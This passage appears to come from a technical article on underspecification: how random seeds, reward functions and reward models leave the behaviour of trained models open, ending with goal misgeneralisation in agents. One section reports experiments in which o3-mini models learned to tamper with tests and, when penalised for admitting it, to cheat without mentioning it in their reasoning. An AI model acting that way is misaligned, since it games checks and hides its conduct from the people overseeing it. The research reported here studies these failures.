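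Two runs with the same accuracy can also be right about different pictures. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures. Part of this increase is unsurprising, since classifiers that mislabel about three quarters of the pictures can do so in many different ways. But the runs' total accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more than we would expect if mistakes were spread randomly among them, so some runs really were better than others.

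### Sentences with one word changed

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT from scratch five times on the same text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models, training it further on a specific task, 20 separate times per task, changing only the seed. With the resulting 100 models per task, they could compare the seed's effect in pretraining with its effect in fine-tuning.

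One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The researchers had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and then with "a woman is walking". A model that ignores gender should give both pairs about the same score. They repeated this for many professions and measured how closely the difference between the two scores correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. All the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, with scores between 0.87 and 0.90, and these scores were only weakly related to how much a model relied on gender.

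This is a direct case of underspecification under a small change, because the sentences differ by a single word or phrase and the task's training data didn't determine how much that difference should matter. The failure isn't structural in the paper's sense, because a model could do well on the ordinary test without a strong gender association.

On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, and the correlation with the gender statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of systems, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing the type of system. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations, so a developer who downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it many times will miss some of the variation.

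R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had already found such differences in 2019. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy was always between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The stress test included pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. In the training data, a second sentence that shared many words with the first usually did follow from it, so a model could score well by relying on overlap and paying little attention to word order.

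D'Amour and colleagues repeated this experiment with their five pretrained models and found that the pretraining seed mattered too. They also added stress tests with spelling mistakes, negations or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true". A model that did well on one kind of stress test was usually little more likely than the others to do well on a different kind. Training many models and keeping the one that passes a particular stress test therefore doesn't solve the problem, because that model may be no better than the rest in other respects.

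### Speech recognition in 2026

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, ran the test on a modern speech-to-text system. They further trained a released model, Granite-Speech-2B, six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using a different seed each time. They measured the word error rate, the number of mistakes in the transcript per hundred words spoken.

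On held-out audiobooks, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings with many different speakers and accents, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who chose the seed with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks would have picked the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

All six runs began with the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When the researchers repeated four of the runs without dropout, most of the variation remained, so the order of the recordings is the most likely cause. The researchers caution that they did not control the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding differences of the kind that affect language models at run time may also contribute.

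The choice of seed affected some groups of speakers more than others. On a separate data set that included speakers' ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A study that trains one model and reports this margin will therefore understate the uncertainty about how well the training method performs.

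A larger, more varied dataset reduced the variation between seeds. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed mattered more than a design choice about audio compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures. With 960 hours, including some recordings that are harder to understand, it mattered less on 24 of the 30. But adding more data of the same kind, by going from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, increased the variation by about a third. Training three times as long on the same 460 hours also increased it. This fits the case of the robot, which can't learn what to do with a painted parcel from more parcels off the same belt.

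### What training fixes and what it leaves to the seed

In the company report *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing training recipes before they repeated one of them with different seeds. Three runs of that recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their test. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain.

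Yet all three models reasoned in Greek and at similar length, typically 132, 148 and 152 words. The low-scoring model failed to end with an answer in the requested form on 41 percent of the questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. Training had fixed the language of the reasoning, but the seed affected how often the model followed the answer format.

The researchers estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points from only three runs, and the data are compatible with any value from 2.3 to 27.7. The test questions also weren't a random sample of the training data, so the scores don't show that the three models fit the training data equally well. The experiment shows how noisy training can be, but it is weaker evidence for underspecification than the speech study.

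The random seed sometimes makes little difference. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, invented 96 languages with different grammars and trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch on each, one per seed. They tested whether each model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical one with an error, such as a wrong ending or word order. The models were right 88.4 percent of the time on average. For the basic order of subject, verb and object, the average over all languages and seeds rounded to 100 percent, so nearly every run must have preferred the correct order in nearly every pair. The average was only 68.7 percent for marking who did the destroying in phrases like "John's destruction of the city", and an average that far below 100 percent doesn't show how much the three runs differed.

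These models saw about 4.1 million sentences that all followed the same grammatical rules. Moving the verb is a small change to a sentence, but the training text contains a lot of evidence about where the verb belongs. In McCoy's experiment, by contrast, swapping "the doctor" and "the lawyer" produced a kind of example that was rare in the training data. The amount of relevant evidence in the training data seems to predict agreement between runs better than the number of words that change.

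Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on a range of tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, average accuracy was 85 percent and the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5 percent of the questions. The theoretical maximum for two models that are each wrong 15 percent of the time is 30 percent. On COPA, a small test of commonsense reasoning, two runs gave different answers about a third of the time, but accuracy also varied widely, so some of those runs may have trained badly.

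### Whether larger models converge

If the training data determined every probability a language model assigns, and training fitted those probabilities perfectly, every seed would lead to the same probabilities. Larger models fit the data better, so we might expect them to differ less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tested this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, using five seeds for each model size from 14 to 410 million parameters.

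They compared the models' probabilities for the next token with a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two models $p$ and $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{x} p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where the sum covers all possible next tokens $x$. It is zero if the models agree completely. For example, if one model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08.

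At the start of training, the models all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then became very similar as they learned how common each token is, which is the same for every seed. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text and quickly became less alike, even though they all kept getting better at predicting text. After that, they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ones ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

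Models with different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare words they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. The training data contain fewer examples of rare words, so they constrain the models' predictions for those words less.

Fehlauer and colleagues used some of the models from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds per size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds, as was the information about grammar and meaning inside the models. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the largest models, and training had visibly gone wrong in both.

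The individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models each chose all four answers to a set of questions equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they picked the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. These small models get many questions wrong, which leaves them a lot of room to disagree, so the result may not carry over to models that answer nearly all the questions correctly.

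*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention each token of a text receives in the same family of models, and compares each run with the average of the other nine runs of the same size. Agreement rose from 0.78 for the smallest models to 0.95 for those with 160 million parameters, and was 0.94 at 410 million. Across the wider group of models that split text into tokens the same way, agreement was 0.83 on real documents, 0.72 when the words were in random order, and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts covered fewer characters, which may explain some of the drop.

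This drop matters because most evidence that larger models converge comes from ordinary text. Like the "heavy" and "red" robots, two models that agree on ordinary text may still disagree on inputs outside the support of the training data. Fitting the data better can make models more alike only on inputs the data cover. On other inputs, they become more alike only if the pipeline favours the same way of generalising in each run.

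The stress tests give mixed results on whether larger models and more training data help. BiT is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more images, and its runs disagreed on 25 percent of ObjectNet predictions, compared with 51 percent for ResNet-50. But BiT's accuracy varied more between runs on images with changed contrast. The comparison is unequal because all the BiT runs shared their pretraining and the ResNet-50 runs did not.

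Ginjala and colleagues repeated their speech experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version of Granite-Speech. Its error rates still varied far more across seeds on Common Voice, where they spanned 2.66 points, than on audiobooks, where they spanned 0.06. The smaller version's error rates spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, but part of that difference arises because it was trained with six seeds and the larger one with three, and fewer runs tend to include less extreme results. If the error rates follow a bell curve, three runs of the smaller version should span about two thirds as much as six, or 5.7 points. The larger model therefore seems more consistent, though three runs can't establish this firmly.

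Repeating the pretraining of a large model is expensive, so little is known about how much the largest ones would vary between runs. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion parameters that another group trained with different seeds in 2024 but has not released. The experiments with BiT, Granite-Speech and Qwen all started from a single pretrained model, so they measure only the variation from the last stage of training. The experiments with BERT showed that different pretraining runs can add more.

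## What a reward function fixes and what it leaves open

Unlike a set of labelled examples, a reward function gives a score in every situation. The parcel robot's reward, for example, covers painted parcels even though none arrive in training. But the reward may still leave much of the robot's behaviour open, even if it is exactly what the designers want and training always finds a policy with the highest possible return, or total reward.

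### Ties between optimal policies

Suppose a robot can put each parcel on a left or a right conveyor belt. Both belts lead to the same lorry, and the robot earns one point per parcel either way. "Always left" and "always right" both earn the highest possible return, yet they never choose the same action. If the robot can tell ten kinds of parcel apart, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal deterministic policies, and any random mixture of left and right is also optimal.

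If the reward covers everything the designers care about, it doesn't matter to them which of these policies they get. But the policies earn equal reward only while both belts work. If the left belt jams, "always left" earns nothing, while "always right" earns as much as before. A policy that checks for jams and switches belts would be better than both, but it earns no more than they do until a belt jams.

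When developers train language models to solve problems, different outputs probably tie for the highest reward very often. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, points out that a reward for the correct final answer is the same whether the solution is short or long, and whether it is in plain text or a structured format. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, many different texts must share the top score.

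### Situations that the policy never reaches

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a common definition of an optimal policy. It is a policy $\pi$ with the highest average return over the possible starting states,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V_\pi(s),$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ and $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect from there. A state that the policy never reaches from any starting state has no effect on this average.

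For example, a robot carries parcels along a corridor and earns a point for each delivery. A room off the corridor contains a shelf of glasses. A robot in the room can drive back out, or drive into the shelf and lose 100 points. The best route goes straight past the room, and the robot never enters the room in training, including during exploration. Two policies that follow this route therefore have the same return, and both are optimal, even if one would drive into the shelf from inside the room and the other would drive back out.

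Xu uses a stricter definition, which requires a best action in every state, including states the policy never reaches. Under this definition, only driving back out of the room is optimal. Training can't enforce it, however, because the robot never collects a reward in the room.

Now suppose that a worn wheel gives the robot a 1 percent chance at each step of veering into the side room. The chance of at least one visit in 100 steps is

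$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

In most runs of 100 steps, the robot's behaviour depends on a choice that training did not determine. The simulation lemma's worst-case bound allows for such losses but doesn't make them less likely.

If the wheel had also been worn in training, the two policies would no longer have the same average return, but the difference could still be small. If the chance of a visit were 1 in 10,000 per step, only about one run in a hundred would include one, and driving into the shelf on those runs would lower the average return by about 1 point.

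### Jumps in the best action

Suppose action A earns 1.00 and action B earns 0.99, and the task then ends. The optimal policy always chooses A. If the reward for A falls by 0.01 and the reward for B rises by 0.01, the optimal policy switches to always choosing B. The highest possible return is still 1.00, and a policy that kept choosing A would lose only 0.01.

Xu studies this contrast for tasks with many steps. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no Q-value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change in any Q-value. The immediate reward contributes at most $\delta$ to this change and later rewards contribute at most $\gamma\Delta$, so $\Delta \le \delta + \gamma\Delta$.

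This also shows when the best action is safe. Let $g$ be the gap between the highest Q-value and the second-highest. The gap can shrink from both ends, so the best action stays the same as long as

$$\delta < \frac{g(1-\gamma)}{2}.$$

With a gap of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee covers only reward changes smaller than 0.00005. Certificates for image classifiers similarly divide a margin by how fast it can shrink.

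When actions tie exactly for best, the gap is zero, and Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change to the reward function can make any one of them the only best action. The proof raises that action's Q-value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and derives the rewards that produce the new Q-values. These rewards differ from the original ones by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent a large change in the policy. If a policy chooses equally among four tied actions and one becomes slightly better, it has to move three quarters of its probability to that action to remain optimal.

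A softmax policy avoids such jumps. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's Q-value and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how evenly it spreads its choices. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy in the example chooses A about 52.5 percent of the time before the change and 47.5 percent after it. In general, Xu shows that the probabilities in any state change by at most

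$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

in total variation distance. The example has only one step, so $\gamma$ is effectively 0 and the limit is 0.05, almost exactly the change that occurs.

The limit is much less useful for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it rises to 5, which is uninformative because total variation distance can't exceed 1. Bringing it back down to 0.05 would take a temperature of 10. In a choice between two actions, a policy at that temperature would pick an action worth 10 points less than the other 27 percent of the time. Developers can therefore make a policy more stable by making it more random, but in long tasks this may make it perform much worse.

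### Evidence for jumps in language models

Xu argues that ties and jumps explain several failures of language models trained by reinforcement learning, including faked reasoning and ignored instructions. The mathematics is sound, but much of the evidence fits the simpler explanation that the reward was incomplete and the models did what earned reward.

In one case, Baker and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks with a reward for passing a set of tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of cheating attempts reached nearly 80 percent. Training with a grader that penalised tampering led to an honest policy. The new grader changed the reward a lot, at least for a model that often can't solve the task honestly, so we would expect a large change in behaviour even without a theory of ties between equally rewarded policies.

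The developers also tried a penalty for any sign of cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model passed more tests honestly than before, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it. Xu treats this as an abrupt jump from one strategy to another, and grants that the size of the change in reward is unknown but argues that its direction matters more. That is true when the two strategies earn nearly equal reward, but otherwise size matters too, and the experiment doesn't show how close they were.

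Fu and colleagues provide better evidence that a reward leaves behaviour open. They studied language models trained with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the share of correct answers from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, but the share of replies that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Three other Qwen models changed in the same directions. The reward didn't depend on whether replies met the constraints, so it didn't preserve the models' earlier tendency to follow them. We can't tell whether following them had no effect on the reward or slightly lowered it by making the problems harder to solve.

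If ties are common, a small extra reward should be enough to select one of the tied behaviours. Xu's example is Aggarwal and Welleck's method for controlling how long a model reasons. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 points for each token by which its reasoning misses a requested length. The models learned to keep to the length without losing accuracy. But a model that misses the length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, almost a third of what it gets for a correct answer, so the penalty is a substantial incentive rather than a small one.

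Xu also tested this directly with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large differences on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu doesn't report how large the modification was. The experiment also compares single trained models, so some of the difference may come from chance. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment, changing the seed alone made a difference of several points. However, training with two different software frameworks gave similar final performance, which supports Xu's reading because it suggests that chance wasn't the main cause.

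The theorems about jumps concern perfectly optimal policies, which trained language models are not. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which smooths the best policy much as a softmax does. Xu discusses both points and suggests that noise in training could push a model from one nearly tied strategy to another, which would also explain some of the variation between runs. This seems plausible, but testing it would require many runs with the same reward and many with a small, measured change to it.

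### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A reward function may not determine a single policy, and a policy doesn't determine the reward function behind it. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with any behaviour. This ambiguity is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer the reward an expert is maximising from the expert's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with an early inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, from 2000, and a partial description of the ambiguity.

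The best-known ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. We assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. We then change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the next step subtracts the potential that each step adds, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The totals for all paths from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

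For example, suppose a corridor has a start, a middle and an end, the robot earns 1 point for reaching the end, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot goes straight there, its return is 0.9. Now let the potentials be 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the end. The step to the middle now earns $0.9 \cdot 5 - 2 = 2.5$ points, and the step to the end earns $1 - 5 = -4$.

| Path | Original return | Return after shaping |
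|---|---|---|
| Straight to the end | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| To the middle, back to the start, then to the end | 0.729 | −1.271 |
| Never reaches the end | 0 | −2 |

Every return is lower by 2, the potential of the start, so the two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. An observer who saw the second function might still think that its designers wanted to keep the robot away from the end, since the robot loses 4 points on arriving there. Because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, it is hard to attribute a goal to a trained agent from its behaviour alone.

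Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward can't be detected from different kinds of data, assuming unlimited data. A complete list of the optimal actions in every state leaves much more open than shaping does, because it doesn't show how bad the other actions are. An expert who never drives into a shelf will behave the same whether the penalty for a collision is 1 point or 1,000. If the data contain only the expert's actual journeys, the reward in places the expert never goes, such as the side room, is practically unconstrained, except that it must be too low to make going there worthwhile.

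An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward function than a perfect one. If the expert follows a softmax policy, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. The same is true when people compare two outcomes. Under the usual model, someone who prefers the better outcome 73 percent of the time values it 1 point more, and someone who prefers it 95 percent of the time values it about 2.9 points more. This only works if the errors follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors rarely do.

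Even perfectly consistent comparisons between outcomes give only their order. Suppose we know that someone ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst. Their values could be 10, 2 and 1, or they could be 10, 9 and 1. In both cases, a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst outcome is worth 5.5 on average, so the person should take the gamble over the middle outcome if the middle outcome is worth 2, but refuse it if the middle outcome is worth 9.

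### When the environment changes

An ambiguity in the reward doesn't matter if all the candidate reward functions lead to the same actions. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data, though not error-free comparisons, leave only harmless ambiguities as long as the agent acts optimally in the environment where the reward was learned. In a new environment, only some of these ambiguities remain harmless.

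Shaping remains harmless because the potentials cancel along any path, however likely that path is. But a robot that has learned the wrong collision penalty may now choose the wrong route. If the new corridor is so narrow that the short route carries a 1 percent risk of hitting the shelf, that risk lowers the reward by 0.01 points on average when the penalty is 1 point, and by 10 points when it is 1,000.

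Another ambiguity arises when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose that driving over a ramp puts the robot in the left lane half the time and in the right lane half the time. One reward function gives 1 point for either lane, and another gives 3 points for the left lane and −1 for the right. Driving over the ramp averages 1 point under both, so it is better than waiting if waiting earns 0.5. If the ramp then tilts so that the robot ends up in the right lane 90 percent of the time, driving over it still earns 1 point under the first function. Under the second, it averages $0.1 \cdot 3 - 0.9 \cdot 1 = -0.6$, so waiting is better.

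Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result, that if the probabilities of an action's results change even slightly, reward functions that are indistinguishable in the old environment can give that action any average reward in the new one. They conclude that data that leaves this ambiguity can't guarantee anything about the new environment. This matters for robots that learn in a simulator, since no simulator matches the real world exactly.

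The theorem shows that such reward functions exist, not that a learner would arrive at one. If the ramp's probabilities move only from 50 to 51 percent, the rewards for the two lanes must differ by 100 points to change the average reward by 1 point. A learning program biased toward moderate rewards would avoid such a function. The problem also disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not the result, although this would rule out many natural rewards.

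### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Reward models are also trained, so they can be underspecified too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, including D'Amour and Heller, studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

A reward model $r$ usually learns from pairs of replies to a prompt $x$, of which people have chosen the better one. The probability that people prefer reply $y_2$ to reply $y_1$ is

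$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding any number $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt does not change how well the model fits the data. Like shaping, this is harmless when one reward model ranks replies to the same prompt. It causes problems when developers combine several reward models, because one may add 5 where another adds 0. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

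Other differences between reward models are harder to remove. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models in each group of 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, when predicting which summary of a Reddit post people preferred.

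The researchers then used a reward model to choose the best of several summaries written by a language model. When they used one of the largest reward models to choose from 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Other reward models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Some drop is expected, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But that doesn't explain why the drop is larger for models with different pretraining. Reward models with the same pretraining apparently share some errors, so scoring summaries with one doesn't reveal the errors it shares with another.

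Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary as the best of 16 in 57 percent of cases if they had the same pretraining and 40 percent if they didn't. Chance would give about 6 percent. Disagreement also grew when the researchers used a reward model to train the summarising model by reinforcement learning, especially when they let it move far from its initial behaviour.

The reward models may also have disagreed about many of the held-out pairs, despite their similar accuracy. The clearest sign of underspecification is therefore that they disagree more as the language model trains and its texts become less like those people judged.

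### Averaging over several reward models

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five whose members differed in either their fine-tuning seed or their pretraining seed. For the largest of these reward models, the table shows the percentage of chosen replies that beat a reply from the original language model, as measured by a still larger reward model.

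| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The benefit was greatest where a single reward model was easiest to exploit. In one experiment, the researchers trained an assistant with the smallest reward models and only a weak penalty for changing its behaviour. The judge's average score for its replies was −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 with five models with different pretraining seeds. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scores were between 1.43 and 1.51. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that wasn't trained on these data showed more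 exploitation than the judge's scores did.

Averaging doesn't help with errors that all the reward models make. Only about 8 percent of the replies in the assistant data were lists, and the replies people preferred contained lists no more often than the ones they rejected. Yet after training with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, and three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers.

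The summaries' length may be a structural failure, since the data slightly favoured longer ones and training exaggerated this. The lists are harder to explain because nothing obvious in the data favoured them. The reward models seem to have generalised beyond the data in a similar way, so their agreement wasn't evidence that people like lists. An ensemble can reveal a gap in the specification only if its members fill that gap differently.

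### More feedback and better guesses

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ways to get diverse reward models with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including training models that share most of their network but have separate output layers, and averaging the weights of models trained under different conditions. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the lower-compute ensembles they know of vary only the fine-tuning, even though varying the pretraining helped most in their experiments.

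Another approach is to collect different kinds of feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. They start with a probability for each possible reward function $R$ and multiply it by the probability of each type of feedback $\mathcal{D}^{(m)}$ under that function:

$$p(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(R)\prod_m p\big(\mathcal{D}^{(m)} \mid R\big).$$

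A reward function that fits the demonstrations but makes the emergency stops very unlikely loses most of its probability. In the model, a supervisor becomes more likely to press the stop button as the robot's mistakes add up, so the timing of a stop indicates how serious the mistakes were, which an expert's perfect demonstrations can't show. Combining demonstrations with stops therefore addresses the kind of ambiguity that made the collision penalty matter in the narrow corridor.

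Baur and colleagues report that policies trained on the combined reward cope better with changes to the environment than policies trained on one type of feedback. This fits a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that two sources of data together leave less open than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. But the experiments used simulated feedback, and real people may not press the stop button according to the formula.

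Feedback about familiar objects, however much there is, doesn't determine the reward for an unfamiliar one. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, give the example of a robot that learns a reward by watching someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. That reward may give an arbitrary score to modelling clay, which wasn't in the demonstrations. Their system uses a language model, GPT-4o, to infer what the person was trying to do, and then which new objects would serve the same purpose. If the inferred goal is "pack art supplies", the system scores the clay as if it were the paintbrush, without changing the learned reward. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by similarity of name, which might pair a paintbrush with a toothbrush.

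The demonstrations are no more informative than before. Someone who packs a paintbrush could also be setting aside only painting supplies, in which case the clay should stay on the table. The language model chooses between these readings using what it learned from other people's texts, so the robot will pack the wrong things if this person meant something else.

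## Agents whose goals agree in training and differ afterwards

Suppose the parcel robot has learned the policy "red", and a light parcel painted red comes down the belt. The robot handles it as skilfully as any other parcel, gripping it firmly and setting it down in the middle of bin A. But bin A is the wrong bin, and the designers' reward correctly gives the point for bin B.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to maximise in the new situation its behavioural objective.

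Two other failures could also leave painted parcels in the wrong place. The red paint could jam the robot's arm, which would be a loss of competence. Or the designers could have given the point for red parcels in bin A by mistake, which would be a misstated reward. We can recognise a misstated reward by checking whether the robot gets a point for putting the painted parcel in bin A. A robot that misgeneralises gets nothing for doing so.

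*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two of these ways, depending on the test. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from round to round. It gets a positive reward for visiting the right next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner program sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

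When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a loss of competence. They also replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still found its way around the obstacles, but it followed the partner from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting. It did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent had never been rewarded for following itself, but the partner had always led to the right spheres in training, so following the partner fitted the rewards as well as visiting the spheres in the right order.

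### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore earn the same reward in every training level as one trying to reach the right-hand end.

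Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies. This behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. A policy that went for the coin would have earned just as much in training, so the pipeline's inductive bias probably explains why the runs agreed.

An agent that ignores the coin still often gets it by accident, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible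 coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When only 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed it much less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced misses further. At 2 percent, an agent that always runs to the right would lose less than 1 percent of its training reward if it missed the coin in about 45 percent of the randomized levels, as the simple program did. Training apparently responded to a difference that small.

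There is no guarantee that it will. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a proxy goal, such as "go right", that leads to the best behaviour under the true goal in all but a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point in each exceptional level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Suppose training stops at some policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If

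$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

it may stop at one that pursues the proxy. For example, if one level in 1,000 is exceptional, this policy still gets at least 99.9 percent of the possible return when the best return in every level is 1. The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but it doesn't give its probability, which depends on the pipeline's inductive bias.

Some exceptions also distinguish the goals better than others. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese after training. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because going to the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

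### Colour, shape and the random seed

In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

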